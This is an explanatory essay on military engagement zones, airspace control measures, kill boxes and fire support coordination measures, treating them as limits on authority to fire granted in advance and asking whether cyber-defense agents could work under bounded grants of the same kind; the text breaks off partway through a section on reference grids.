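# Engagement zones, kill boxes and airspace control measures as limits on pre-authorized fire, and whether cyber-defense agents can be given limits of the same kind

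## Authority to fire granted in advance, and what its limits must specify

Pre-granted authority is permission to attack that a commander gives before anyone knows which target will appear. The commander therefore has to specify where and when the target must be found, what kind of thing it must be, and how sure of that the shooter has to be. Armed forces have several tools for setting these conditions. An engagement zone is a block of airspace in which one kind of weapon is assigned to deal with air threats. An airspace control measure is a published rule for a volume of air, such as a corridor or an altitude boundary. A kill box is a three-dimensional area in which forces may attack surface targets without further coordination with the headquarters that set it up. All of these depend on a settled geography, which computer networks lack, so it is an open question whether software that defends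 networks can work under limits of the same kind.

Much of the American vocabulary comes from *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual for joint air defense. A newer edition came out on 6 April 2023. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* lists the changes the service made to its own doctrine to match the new edition. Several are slight, such as replacing "attaining" with "achieving" in one definition. The 2017 wording is still a fair guide to the concepts.

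### Why the permission comes first

Under what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call centralized control, an air defense fire unit must get permission from a higher headquarters to engage each track (each object its sensors are following). This reduces the risk of shooting at friendly aircraft, and it is the normal arrangement for engaging aircraft.

Centralized control of engagements works badly against ballistic missiles, which are fast, hard to detect and in the air for only minutes. For these the manual recommends responses planned and rehearsed beforehand, with the authority to engage at "the lowest practical level". A single commander also cannot direct the detailed actions of many units at once, though modern displays tempt senior officers to try. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) acknowledges that commanders in several recent operations came close to running missions from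 headquarters, and warns that this may fail in "a fully stressed, dynamic combat environment". The warning is plausible, but it is the service's judgment of its own practice and not a test result.

When a unit loses voice, data link and chat with its headquarters, it enters what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call autonomous operations. The unit's commander takes full responsibility for engaging hostile targets, under the rules and directives that arrived before the link failed. If no usable instructions arrived in time, the unit has only its right of self-defense.

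Having to consult many agencies can also cause delay. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), an advisory that the service labels non-authoritative, says that coordination among local, state and federal agencies can slow the response to an attack on a base inside the United States unless planners settle it in advance.

### Engagement authority and the rules around it

Engagement authority is the authority to decide that a unit will attack a target. In the US system it starts with the joint force commander, who normally delegates it to an area air defense commander. The area commander may pass it on to regional or sector commanders, and sometimes down to individual batteries. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require the area commander to specify the "conditions and limits" of any such delegation. Those limits often depend on the kind of target. In an example from the Joint Chiefs'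 manual, short-range units hold the authority to engage cruise missiles and unmanned aircraft, surface-to-air missile units hold it for ballistic missiles, and for enemy aircraft it normally stays at sector level or higher.

Engagement authority is easy to confuse with two related powers. Identification authority lets its holder label an unknown contact as friendly or hostile. Commit authority lets its holder order preparations, such as sending a fighter to intercept or telling a battery to track, but does not permit firing. A commander may grant commit authority widely and withhold engagement authority so that a junior headquarters does not widen a war by accident.

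Rules of engagement are orders that state when, against whom and with what force a unit may act. They can forbid a shot that every other condition would allow. For example, a pilot may have to hold fire on a hostile aircraft within weapons range because it is beyond visual range or across an international border.

Apart from any authority granted in advance, unit commanders always keep the right and the obligation to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, which the manual's glossary defines as the threat of imminent use of force. The response must be proportional, meaning it may not exceed what is needed to respond decisively. A unit that a missile directly threatens may normally engage it, "friend or foe". The guidance is less settled on whether self-defense covers protecting others. The Joint Chiefs of Staff include other US forces in the vicinity, while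 the U.S. Air Force advisory says self-defense "may or may not" extend to others and refers commanders to the special instructions for the operation.

### Knowing what the target is

A target is positively identified when an observer recognizes its shape, a sensor picks up its characteristic emissions, or its transponder correctly answers an electronic challenge (the "identification friend or foe" system). Procedural identification relies instead on where an aircraft is, where it is heading, and whether it complies with the airspace control measures. An aircraft that complies counts as friendly, and one that doesn't may count as hostile unless it has been positively identified as something else.

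The procedural method can be used when the better one cannot, but it is weaker. An enemy who learns the corridor can fly down it, and a friendly pilot with a damaged aircraft may have to leave it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff treat the choice as a trade-off for the commander to decide. A commander facing many simultaneous attackers that might carry weapons of mass destruction may accept low-confidence identification, and a higher risk of killing friendly forces, so that no attacker gets through.

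Some identification shortcuts add risks. Operators may apply one aircraft's identity to the others in its formation, which the manual calls "guilt by association". Patriot batteries and ships with the Aegis combat system can also identify tracks with no person in the loop. This saves time when the sky is crowded, but the manual lists its risks as mistaken identity, friendly fire, attacks on civilians and accidental protection of the enemy.

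### The grant as a formula

With these pieces, a bounded grant takes a compact form. A unit may engage target $x$ at time $t$ only if

$$x \in Z \;\wedge\; t_0 \le t \le t_1 \;\wedge\; x \in C \;\wedge\; x \notin N \;\wedge\; I(x,t)$$

Here $Z$ is the zone, and $x \in Z$ means the target is inside it at time $t$. The grant runs from $t_0$ to $t_1$. $C$ is the set of allowed target classes, $N$ is the protected list (people, places or systems that the unit may not attack even inside the zone), and $I$ is true when the identification rule is met. $\wedge$ means "and", so one false condition is enough to withhold permission.

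In practice, the conditions in the formula are spread across the air defense plan, the airspace control order (which publishes the measures in force), the rules of engagement and the special instructions, and the unit has to combine them. Part of $I$ comes from the weapons control status, an order that sets whether units may fire at anything not identified as friendly, only at what they have identified as hostile, or only in self-defense or on command. Zones can also move, as they do with the aircraft carrier in a naval group.

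"Only if" means that the conditions are necessary. Meeting them neither obliges anyone to shoot nor suspends the law of war. Self-defense is an alternative to the whole line above, so a unit under attack or imminent threat may fire whatever $Z$ and $N$ are.

Suppose a short-range battery guards an air base on these terms (the numbers are invented):

- $Z$: within 8 km of the runway and below 3,000 m
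- $t_0$ to $t_1$: 04:00 to 10:00
- $C$: unmanned aircraft and cruise missiles
- $N$: two survey drones that the base's engineers fly
- $I$: no friendly reply to an electronic challenge, and a position off every published approach route

At 06:20 the radar shows an object 5 km out at 400 m, silent and off every route, that is neither of the survey drones. The operator turns a camera on it and sees a helicopter with a crew. The helicopter meets four of the conditions for firing but not the one on target class, so the battery may not fire on the authority it was granted in advance. It can report the track to the sector commander, who may hold engagement authority for aircraft. If the helicopter opens fire, the battery can defend itself.

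A limit on target class is useful here because the helicopter may well be a friendly one with a dead transponder. But the limit worked only because somebody could see what the object was. In fog, if software labeled the helicopter a large drone, all five conditions would be met and the battery would fire at a crewed aircraft, believing its orders allowed it.

### What a zone settles

The Joint Chiefs of Staff define an engagement zone by where "responsibility for engagement" normally rests, and leave it to other orders to specify which targets a unit may engage there and with what weapons. The condition $x \in Z$ therefore usually assigns responsibility to a unit, such as a battery, without making x a target. An airliner that strays into the zone does not become an enemy by doing so. International air corridors stay open to civilian aircraft, including an adversary's, until the proper authority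 closes the route and notifies airmen.

Measures on the ground follow a similar logic. In the Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021), a fire support coordination measure is meant both to speed up attacks on targets and to safeguard friendly forces. Permissive measures favor speed by removing a coordination step that would otherwise apply, while restrictive measures favor protection by adding a step or forbidding certain fires. These measures have little to do with whether a target is hostile. For example, the dictionary's definition of the fire support coordination line does not mark the area on either side as enemy. It requires a unit to coordinate its fires short of the line with the commander who drew it, and its fires beyond the line with the other commanders affected.

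The weapons free zone, which commanders may set up around key facilities other than air bases, comes closest to an exception. Inside it, units may fire at anything they have not positively recognized as friendly. Location matters far more there, but fire still depends on identification, with the test being whether a target is known to be friendly rather than whether it is known to be hostile.

Crossing a boundary can still be useful evidence of hostile intent. The US Navy's ballistic missile submarine bases at Kings Bay in Georgia and Bangor in Washington have prohibited airspace overhead. According to a U.S. Air Force advisory, an incursion alerts the security force to use its defenses. The aviation regulator said the areas were meant to reduce low overflights and make potentially hostile aircraft easier to identify. With fewer innocent aircraft in the area, an incursion is stronger evidence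 of hostile intent, though the intruder may still be a lost pilot.

### From airspace to networks

A cyber-defense agent is software that chooses and carries out defensive actions on a network without a human approving each one. It might isolate an infected machine, suspend a user's account or block traffic from an address. The reasons for granting it authority in advance are the same as in air defense. An intrusion can spread before an analyst has read the first alert, and the attack may disable the channel the agent would use to request approval. The agent's grant of authority can take the same form as the battery's, with a scope of permitted systems, actions and times in place of the battery's airspace and hours. It is much less obvious what should replace $Z$. The Department of Defense defines its "directive authority for cyberspace operations" as authority to issue orders to all of the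 department's components, which limits the authority by organization and does not mention place.

Four questions apply to the battery and the agent alike.

1. Can anyone define the limit? Coordinates and altitudes make this fairly easy in the air, though the edges cause trouble. An enemy aircraft may cross into the next sector in the middle of an engagement, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggest buffer zones in which one sector can authorize fire into its neighbor's airspace.

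2. Can the shooter or agent tell, at the moment of decision, whether the target is inside? A limit may be exact on the map and invisible from the gun. Crews who aim by eye often cannot make out airspace boundaries at all, so the manual advises planners to route friendly corridors beyond the range of such weapons where possible. Protected lists have the same weakness: many small friendly drones carry no transponder and look just like the enemy's.

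3. Do the effects stay inside? An interceptor that hits its target over a city drops debris on the city, and planners have to allow for that. Stopping is also slower than deciding to stop. After an order to "cease engagement", missiles already in flight may carry on to the target; only the emergency order "hold fire" requires crews to prevent the intercept, and then only "if technically possible".

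4. Who or what enforces the limit, apart from the shooter's own judgment? Under centralized control a headquarters can refuse each shot. Under the looser decentralized mode it watches and steps in by exception. A unit in autonomous operations has no one watching, and only its own reading of its orders keeps it within them. The broken link that makes pre-granted authority necessary therefore also removes the outside check on how the unit uses it. A cyber-defense agent that loses contact with its operators is in the same position, unless something else on the network can block its actions.

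## Airspace control measures and air defense engagement zones

*Joint Airspace Control* (2014), a U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff manual for all the services, includes a template for requesting an airspace control measure. The unit that wants the measure enters its type, its location in latitude and longitude, its altitudes, its start and end times, the aircraft or mission that will use it, the agency that will control it, and any comments.

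The form fixes $Z$, $t_0$ and $t_1$ exactly in the formula for a bounded grant, but it has no entries for target classes, protected lists or identification. The name of a measure may imply a rule about firing, as "weapons free zone" does, but otherwise the form specifies only who may use a volume of airspace.

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Airspace Control* (2024), published more than nine years after the American manual, describes nearly the same system. It adopts the American categories of airspace control measures but calls the measures "means".

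### From request to order

Requests go first to the component commanders, who run the land, sea and air parts of a joint force. They resolve conflicts among their own units' requests and forward the result by a deadline to the airspace control authority, the officer responsible for the whole airspace. That officer normally also commands the air component and the area air defenses, because the three jobs are closely connected.

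Suppose the army wants a block of air kept clear for rocket fire from 14:00 to 16:00, and the air force has a tanker refueling aircraft in it. The airspace control authority might move the tanker, delay the rockets or split the block by altitude. If the army and air force can't agree to any of these, the joint force commander decides. The airspace control authority's power to refuse a request for airspace is separate from the power to approve or forbid the combat operation behind it, even when one officer holds both.

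The authority then publishes the airspace control order, normally one for the whole area. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Airspace Control* (2021), the order covers the same 24 hours as the air tasking order, which lists the day's missions. Changes are issued as needed or at set intervals. One division of the air operations center resolves conflicts while the order is being prepared, and another handles changes after it is published.

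Finally, the units have to load the order. NATO wants it sent well before it takes effect, so that staffs have time to extract what concerns them and pass it on. Standard message formats let a battery's computer read the coordinates without anyone retyping them.

Even a unit that has loaded the latest order may not know about every measure in force. The airspace control authority can let controllers agree on changes with the affected users before anyone formally amends the order, and NATO expects commanders to comply with active measures that the latest order doesn't contain. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that the dimensions of some short-notice routes may not appear in the order, and that army helicopters can use certain low routes without the authority's approval. A multinational force may need several versions of the order on different networks, because some of the information is classified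 and can't be shared with every partner. Software that only reads the file can't fill any of these gaps, though a crew can fill some by asking over the radio.

In urgent combat the authority may also approve deviations from the published procedures, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff say it should first notify all affected air defense units and airspace users.

### Positive and procedural control

Under positive control, a controller uses radar, identification equipment, data links and radios to locate and identify each aircraft and stay in continuous communication with it. Under procedural control, airspace users follow published rules about where and when to fly, without a controller having to track them. These methods of directing traffic are distinct from positive and procedural identification, which are methods of deciding what a detected object is.

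For a given volume of traffic, positive control carries the least risk but requires the most resources. The Joint Chiefs of Staff would ideally use it across the whole area, but mountains block radar and there is rarely enough equipment. They recommend first deciding where efficiency matters most and using standing procedural measures wherever positive control isn't feasible. The U.S. Air Force also gives priority to the places where the commander will tolerate the least risk.

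NATO notes that positive control is more vulnerable than procedural control to jamming and cyber attack. A force can also degrade its own positive control, since jamming enemy radar may make it harder for friendly controllers to identify aircraft. Plans for positive control must therefore include procedures to fall back on, and everyone must receive these before the radios fail, because there may be no way to send them afterwards.

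Some things that fly, such as cruise missiles, can't be under positive control at all. Cruise missiles are fast, maneuverable and hard to track on radar. NATO instead manages them with timing, restricted zones around the launch point and the target, and corridors between the two. Drones fall in between. A drone normally exchanges data with its operator almost continuously, but if the link drops, it flies a programmed profile, perhaps circling for a while to regain contact before heading home. Other airspace users need to know that profile in advance, because nobody can redirect the drone while the link is down.

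### Corridors, restricted zones and altitude lines

An air corridor is a route reserved for friendly aircraft so that friendly forces don't fire on them. Types include transit corridors, which cross the rear area; low-level transit routes, which pass through the forward area; and safe lanes, which connect an air base to the nearest route. NATO advises planners to keep transit routes away from weapons free zones and base defense zones. A pilot who drifts from a nearby route into a weapons free zone has little protection, because crews there don't have to establish that a target is hostile before firing.

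A minimum-risk route is a temporary corridor recommended for fast fixed-wing aircraft, mainly for crossing the front line. "Minimum risk" refers only to known hazards, so the route's safety depends on the quality of the intelligence used to plan it. Aircraft supporting ground troops don't usually use one near the target, where friendly troops and their weapons are often close by, so they lack the protection of a published route there.

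A restricted operations zone reserves airspace for one activity, such as refueling, dropping parachutists, flying drones or launching missiles. Others can fly aircraft or fire shells through it only if they planned this beforehand or coordinate with the controlling agency.

A coordinating altitude separates airspace users by height and marks where one controlling agency takes over from another. For example, the ground force might control helicopters and drones below 1,000 m, while the air force controls jets above it. Anyone who wants to fly or fire through the coordinating altitude should coordinate with the agencies concerned.

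The US system has a second altitude line, the coordination level, below which fixed-wing aircraft normally don't fly. The airspace control plan must specify whether this level is advisory or mandatory. One NATO document uses the same term in two ways. A footnote gives the American meaning, but the annex defines it as an altitude that establishes control responsibilities, which is closer to the American coordinating altitude. An allied staff that reads only the annex could misunderstand an American order even if the altitude in it is correct.

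Altitudes also need a common reference. An altitude limit is easy to define, but aircraft usually measure height by air pressure, and near sea level a pressure setting that is wrong by 10 hectopascals shifts the reading by about 80 m. Two aircraft that both report 1,000 m may therefore be at different heights. NATO asks planners to name the pressure reference they use and to explain any buffers for variation.

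Small drones strain these arrangements because so many of them fly low. NATO suggests sending smaller drones along the routes that slow army aircraft use below the coordination level, which would also help air defenders tell friendly drones from hostile ones. France recorded a reservation, warning that drones on these routes could endanger helicopter formations. NATO also wants planners to limit how easily an enemy could exploit the procedures for identifying drones, which is difficult when those procedures depend on flying a predictable route.

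More detailed procedures are in manuals that the public can't read. One is *Airspace Control* (2023) by ALSSA, a center that writes tactical manuals for all the US services. ALSSA asked for feedback on it in February 2025 and prepared a project approval package that April, which looks like the start of a revision.

### Who may fire in each engagement zone

Engagement zones assign responsibility and also warn friendly pilots, because the published order shows where each kind of weapon is likely to fire. NATO's definitions differ slightly from the American ones, which refer to responsibility. NATO defines a missile engagement zone as airspace "normally reserved for engagements by surface-to-air missile weapon systems". This wording sounds more exclusive, but both definitions use "normally", which leaves room for exceptions.

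In a **fighter engagement zone**, fighters are responsible for engaging targets. The zone usually lies above and beyond the reach of short-range ground defenses. Commanders use one when fighters have a clear advantage, for example in range or under the rules of engagement. A surface-to-air missile unit may fire into the zone only in self-defense, or if somebody has positively identified the target as hostile and a higher authority has assigned it to the unit.

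In a **missile engagement zone**, responsibility for engaging air threats passes to surface-to-air missile units. Fighters are now the outside shooters, and they also risk being hit by the missiles. NATO requires anyone crossing a coordination measure to coordinate with the authority that controls it, and warns that unannounced crossings may lead to friendly fire. Naval forces allow a fighter in hot pursuit to enter a crossover zone just beyond the missile zone to finish an interception, but its crew must count down the seconds until it engages. The US Marines' crossover zone instead overlaps the fighter and missile zones so that controllers can choose the better weapon.

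The Joint Chiefs of Staff set no separate identification test for the missile zone in their airspace manual. A missile crew in its own zone uses the test set by its weapons control status and rules of engagement.

Missile engagement zones are either high-altitude, for high-altitude missile systems, or low-altitude, for low- and medium-altitude systems. The American table assigns the high-altitude zone to surface-to-surface missiles, evidently a misprint for surface-to-air. The highest interceptions of ballistic missiles take place above most aircraft, but the debris falls through the airspace those aircraft use, so the Joint Chiefs of Staff want procedures for rapidly clearing aircraft from wherever it may fall.

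In a later manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff widened the definitions of the missile and joint zones to cover ballistic missiles. These are easier to identify, because no airliner or friendly fighter flies a ballistic path.

A **short-range air defense engagement zone** protects something valuable with short-range weapons, and may lie inside a high- or low-altitude missile zone. A fighter or a larger missile unit has to coordinate with whoever controls the zone to fire through it. The orders in force set the identification test, as they do in the larger missile zones. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that centralized control may not be possible in these zones, so there may be nobody outside the crew to refuse a shot. NATO calls visual identification of aircraft difficult and risky, and says operators of visually aimed weapons normally have only a short time to decide. A base defense zone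 is similar, and covers the reach of the short-range weapons around an air base. It has its own entry, exit and transponder procedures, which give the crew a better way to recognize aircraft that belong there.

In a **joint engagement zone**, fighters and ground missile batteries engage targets in the same airspace at the same time. A commander may still give them different priorities, such as enemy aircraft for the fighters and enemy missiles for the batteries. Identification is much more important here because no boundary restricts where either can fire within the zone. Either the zone must be under positive control, or every weapon system in it must be able to distinguish enemy, neutral and friendly aircraft accurately. If a force can meet neither condition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff tell it to set up separate fighter and missile zones.

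That advice suggests that separate zones are partly a substitute for knowledge. A commander with a good enough picture of the air can let every weapon fire anywhere in the area, and otherwise keeps the weapons apart. Naval practice follows the same pattern. Separate zones are the normal method at sea, and NATO allows ships and fighters to share airspace only when the air picture and communications are reliable. Even then, commanders may name separate zones in advance so that they can return to them. Another naval method puts a protection zone around each friendly ship or aircraft that moves with it.

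The outside check on a missile crew is strongest in the fighter zone, where someone else must assign the crew its target. In the short-range zone, where the weapons stand next to what they defend and crews have the least time to identify a target, there may be nobody outside the crew to catch a mistake.

### An unidentified aircraft on its way in

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an aircraft is heading for the coast at 250 m/s, or 15 km a minute, and its transponder doesn't respond. The missile zone extends from the coast to 80 km offshore, where the fighter zone begins, and a minimum-risk route starts 50 km offshore.

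| Time | Distance from coast | Where it is | Who normally engages | What a coastal missile battery needs before firing | How the battery labels it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 110 km | Fighter zone | Fighters | Positive identification as hostile, and assignment by higher authority | Unknown |
| 14:02 | 80 km | Missile zone | The battery | Whatever its weapons control status demands, plus permission if control is centralized | Unknown |
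| 14:04 | 50 km | Minimum-risk route inside the missile zone | The battery | Positive identification that overrides the aircraft's compliance with the route | Presumed friendly |

The battery may fire in self-defense at any of these points.

At 14:00 the controller sends two fighters to look at the aircraft, which may be friendly even though its transponder is silent. The airspace control order includes lines where friendly aircraft switch off their transponders on the way to a target and switch them on again on the way back, and the pilot may have forgotten to switch it back on. The aircraft may also lack the right equipment. NATO requires forces entering an operation to have Mode 5, a current type of transponder, but Denmark recorded that not all its air force and navy platforms had it yet. NATO warns against relying on an electronic interrogation alone and wants at least one other source.

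By 14:02 the fighters haven't arrived and nobody has learned anything new about the aircraft, but it has crossed the line, which changes the battery's situation. If the battery's orders allow it to fire only at targets it has identified as hostile, it still has to wait. If they allow it to fire at anything not identified as friendly, without further permission, it may now shoot an aircraft it was forbidden to shoot before the crossing. The fighters are also approaching a zone where missile units are responsible for air defense, so they must coordinate before following the aircraft in.

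At 14:04, within the published hours, the aircraft turns onto the route at the right altitude and heading. The battery now presumes it is friendly, although an enemy who knew the route could fly it the same way.

The presumption also depends on the pilot and the battery having the same route. Suppose the airspace control authority moved the route 5 km north at noon and the battery missed the change. The battery would then see a friendly pilot on the new route as an intruder and an aircraft on the old route as safe, even though the pilot and the battery were both following their orders correctly.

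### How delay eats into a boundary

Delay affects both the picture of the air and the rules that crews apply to it.

A radar track shows where an aircraft was at the last update. If the aircraft flies at speed $v$ and the track is $\tau$ seconds old, the aircraft has covered a distance of

$$d = v\tau$$

An object flying at 250 m/s will be 3 km from its last reported position if its track is 12 seconds old. A drone flying at 40 m/s would be only 480 m away. The 12 seconds is an assumption, based on a long-range surveillance radar, which can take about that long to complete a turn. The radar that guides a missile updates much faster.

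Under a sample NATO risk table, artillery trajectories may pass no closer than 2 km to a fixed-wing aircraft and 1 km to a helicopter when troops are in contact with the enemy and the ground commander approves. The table allows no risk to civil aviation from any military system. An aircraft flying at 250 m/s covers 3 km in 12 seconds, so a 12-second-old track could be off by more than the 2 km separation.

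Software can reduce the error by projecting the aircraft's position along its last known course, leaving only the error from changes in course or speed. Suppose the aircraft starts a level turn at constant speed just after the last update. After 12 seconds, it is about 0.7 km from the projected position if its sideways acceleration is 10 m/s², and about 2 km away in a hard turn at 30 m/s². Projection therefore helps less with a pilot who is trying to avoid being hit than with an airliner.

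A planner who doesn't trust the projection needs a 3 km buffer. In a zone where a crew may fire, the buffer goes inside the edge, so that a target that appears to be in bounds is in bounds. Around a protected corridor, it goes outside the edge, so that a friendly aircraft that appears to have strayed slightly is still protected. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call such a space a buffer zone. It separates one airspace control measure from another, and pilots may pass through it without coordination.

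Buffers take up a lot of room in small zones. In a square firing zone with sides of length $L$ and a buffer $b$ inside every edge, the share that remains usable is

$$\left(1 - \frac{2b}{L}\right)^2$$

as long as $L$ is greater than $2b$. With a 3 km buffer, a 20 km square keeps 49% of its area and a 10 km square keeps 16%. A 6 km square keeps nothing. Its boundaries may be perfectly exact, but a crew with 12-second-old tracks could never be certain that a fast aircraft was inside.

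During a 20-second interceptor flight, the target covers another 5 km, and a guided missile will follow it across a boundary into a corridor. A crew that wants the hit to happen inside the zone also has to allow for this movement.

Orders go out of date more slowly, but the delays are much longer. The U.S. Air Force gives no standard number of changes a day, so take 12, evenly spaced. The gap between updates is $T = 24/12 = 2$ hours. A change that just misses an update waits almost two hours, and one that becomes ready just before an update waits almost no time. If changes are equally likely to become ready at any moment, the average wait is

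$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T (T-s)\,ds = \frac{T}{2} = 1 \text{ hour}$$

where $s$ is the time since the last update. With a single order each day and no changes in between, the average would be 12 hours and the maximum 24. Uneven spacing makes things worse. If the gaps alternate between one hour and three, there are still 12 updates a day, but the average wait rises to 75 minutes, because more changes become ready during the long gaps. The longest wait is three hours.

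The buffer for these delays has to be in time, with a period when the old and new rules overlap. A buffer in space cannot cover them, because an aircraft at 250 m/s flies 900 km in one hour and 1,800 km in two.

Suppose the authority decides at 12:10 to move the corridor 5 km north, updates go out at even hours, and units need up to 30 minutes to load an order. The change goes out at 14:00, and every unit should have it by 14:30. Pilots should therefore keep to the old corridor until 14:30. Batteries should protect both corridors from then until the last aircraft on the old route has landed or left, perhaps at 15:00. The move takes nearly three hours from the decision to the end of the overlap. The overlap also adds risk, because an enemy who knows either route can use it to get in.

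NATO allows controllers to shorten the wait by agreeing on the change over the radio, but this only works for units that can hear them. A battery that has lost its link still has the last order it loaded, which becomes more out of date with each update.

An end time written into the order helps in that case, since the battery needs only a clock to apply it. NATO's time slot works this way, restraining certain activities for a set period to give other users more freedom, then ending automatically. But automatic endings are safe only for some kinds of rule. A cut-off battery holds fire when its permission to fire expires, at the risk of letting an attacker through, but it becomes freer to shoot when a restraint expires. If headquarters has extended a restraint from 15:00 to 16:00 and the battery never got the message, it may fire at 15:01 into airspace that friendly aircraft are still using.

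## Kill boxes and fire support coordination measures

A pilot who attacks a truck convoy flies through air that one commander controls and drops bombs on ground that another commander is responsible for. Friendly troops may be near the convoy, and friendly artillery may be about to shell it. Engagement zones cover only targets in the air, so for targets on the ground armed forces use fire support coordination measures, which are lines and areas that determine whose agreement a unit needs before it attacks.

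The main public account of these measures is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Fire Support* (2019). For several of them, including the free-fire area and the kill box, it warns that designation is "not authorization to fire indiscriminately into the area".

### Lines and areas on the ground

| Measure | Type | Effect | Who usually sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated fire line | Permissive | Beyond it, guns, mortars and other surface weapons may hit ground targets without asking the commander who owns the area | Brigade or division |
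| Fire support coordination line | Permissive on the far side | Short of it, attackers coordinate with the commander who drew it; beyond it, with the other commanders affected | Land or amphibious force commander |
| Free-fire area | Permissive | Any weapon may fire into it without further coordination with the headquarters that set it up | Division or higher |
| No-fire area | Restrictive | No fire, and no effects of fire, with two exceptions | A unit of any size |
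| Restrictive fire area | Restrictive | Fire that exceeds the stated restrictions needs coordination with the headquarters that set it up | Battalion or higher |

Small units can restrict fire, but usually only a division or higher headquarters can loosen restrictions on it. This makes sense when wrongly permitting an attack is worse than wrongly delaying one, but delay can be worse when troops under attack need fire on a place that another unit has closed to it. The no-fire area therefore has an exception for when an enemy inside it attacks friendly troops. If the troops need immediate protection, their commander may respond with the minimum force needed to defend them. The headquarters responsible for the area may also approve individual missions.

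No-fire areas also turn entries on a protected list into boundaries a gun crew can check. The United States keeps a no-strike list of things its forces may not attack, and a separate list of targets they may attack only under restrictions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell staffs to review both lists and set suitable measures based on them, and warn that failing to do so may lead to the deaths of civilians near a target. A hospital on the no-strike list might get a circular no-fire area with a radius of 500 m. A dam might get a restrictive fire area that allows guided bombs but not unguided shells.

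An artillery battery can fire beyond a coordinated fire line without asking the local ground commander, but it still has to coordinate the airspace its shells will pass through. Fewer restrictions apply in a free-fire area, which pilots can also use to jettison bombs, but the rules of engagement and the law of war still apply to each target.

The fire support coordination line is the hardest of these measures to place. Air strikes short of the line need the ground commander's approval in near real time, even if they were planned the day before. A line that is too close gets in the way of troops advancing quickly, while one that is too far out can create a sanctuary for the enemy. For example, if a division's guns reach 30 km and the line is 50 km away, the guns can't reach an enemy unit between those distances, and aircraft can't attack it without the ground commander's approval.

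The US Marines created the battlefield coordination line to deal with this. In the example, they could draw one at 30 km and let Marine aircraft attack anything between the two lines without asking the ground commander again. Kill boxes can also open the same strip to attack.

In exceptional circumstances, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's airspace manual allows forces that can't coordinate, for example because they have lost radio contact, to attack targets beyond the fire support coordination line, at a higher risk of friendly fire. The exception doesn't cover targets on the near side, where most of the friendly troops are. The manual also requires attackers to keep the effects of their weapons from reaching the line or anything behind it, so a bomb aimed just beyond the line may break the rule even if it hits its target.

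### What a kill box permits

A kill box normally combines a fire support coordination measure on the ground with an airspace control measure above it. The ground measure lets forces attack targets in the box without further coordination with the commander who set it up and without terminal attack control, in which a trained controller directs the aircraft and clears each attack. The airspace measure keeps other aircraft out and separates the attacking aircraft from friendly shells. Friendly ground forces must also stay out of the box.

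The Joint Chiefs of Staff call the kill box "a measure, not a mission". Setting one up doesn't order anyone to attack, and an empty box can stay open all day without anyone firing into it.

American doctrine has used two main types of kill box since 2005. According to *Kill Box Update* (Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith, 2008), a blue box permits only air-to-surface fire. A purple box also permits artillery and other indirect fire from the surface, so it usually needs an altitude restriction for the aircraft and a limit on the surface fire.

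A height limit on shells restricts how a battery can shoot. If air resistance is ignored, a shell that leaves the gun at angle $\theta$ and lands a distance $R$ away on level ground reaches a maximum height of

$$h = \frac{R\tan\theta}{4}$$

Suppose aircraft in a purple box stay above 4,000 m, shells must stay below 3,500 m, and the target is 20 km from the gun. A shot at 45° would peak at 5,000 m and break the limit. A shot at 30° would peak at about 2,900 m, but the shell would have to leave the barrel about 7% faster to reach the target. Air resistance makes the real peak somewhat higher for the same range and angle. The peak is around 10 km short of the target, which may be outside the box, so the battery has to coordinate that airspace separately.

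An open kill box sets the zone $Z$ and the times in the formula for a bounded grant. The allowed classes $C$, the protected list $N$ and the identification rule $I$ still apply. Forces must be able to identify the intended target before they release a weapon, even when they found it only minutes earlier. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, one aircrew may in some cases carry out every step of an attack, from finding the target to assessing the damage, and also hold the engagement authority. With no controller clearing the attack, the crew's judgment may then be the last check on whether the target is lawful.

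The box helps that judgment only by making a vehicle inside less likely to be friendly, since orders keep friendly troops out. Those orders don't go to the civilians who live there, so the box doesn't help distinguish a farmer's truck from a military one.

### Requesting, opening and closing a box

The detailed procedures are in *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Planning and Employment* (2022), from the Air Land Sea Application Center (now ALSSA). Its distribution is restricted, but public documents outline the process. A component identifies the need for a kill box during its ordinary targeting and planning. The supported commander, whose operation the other forces are assisting, establishes the box after consulting superior, subordinate and adjacent commanders. The staff then publishes the box's type, start time and duration by voice and data link.

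Suppose an army corps wants aircraft to attack an enemy column in a valley. The times and places in this example are invented, and "open", "closed" and "canceled" have their ordinary meanings.

- At 08:00 the corps staff asks for a blue box over the valley. Planners look for friendly patrols, protected sites and other flights in the area.
- At 10:00 the box appears in an update to the airspace control order, effective from 11:00 to 17:00.
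- At 11:00 it opens. Aircraft may now attack targets they have identified, as long as their rules of engagement allow it.
- At 13:30 a friendly patrol has to cross the valley. The corps closes the box but leaves it on the map, and anyone who wants to attack has to coordinate again.
- At 14:15 the patrol is clear and the box reopens.
- At 16:00 the column has gone. The corps cancels the box an hour early and releases the airspace.

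Missing the 11:00 message only wastes some fuel, but a pilot who misses the one at 13:30 may bomb the patrol. The pilot can't learn of the change from the order loaded before takeoff, because it shows the box as effective until 17:00. A pilot could call to check the status before every attack, but this would bring back some of the coordination the box was meant to remove, and it wouldn't work with a dead radio.

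The 2022 manual gives other ways to announce a kill box when targets appear or change too quickly for an update to the airspace control order. But Fillman and DeFore (2022), in *Kill Box Update 2022*, argue that a box should appear in the order or an update to it, because otherwise making sure everyone knows the box exists is very difficult. They note that updates may have come up to 12 times a day at the start of past large-scale operations.

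### The grid

Planners can draw a kill box around a valley or within a radius of a point, but they usually build it from the cells of a reference grid so that everyone can find it from a short name. The current American grid, the Global Area Reference System, divides the whole Earth into cells that span half a degree of latitude and half a degree of longitude.

One minute of latitude is about one nautical mile (1.85 km), so every cell is about 30 nautical miles from north to south. Lines of longitude converge toward the poles, so the width of a cell in nautical miles at latitude $\varphi$ is

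$$w = 30\cos\varphi$$

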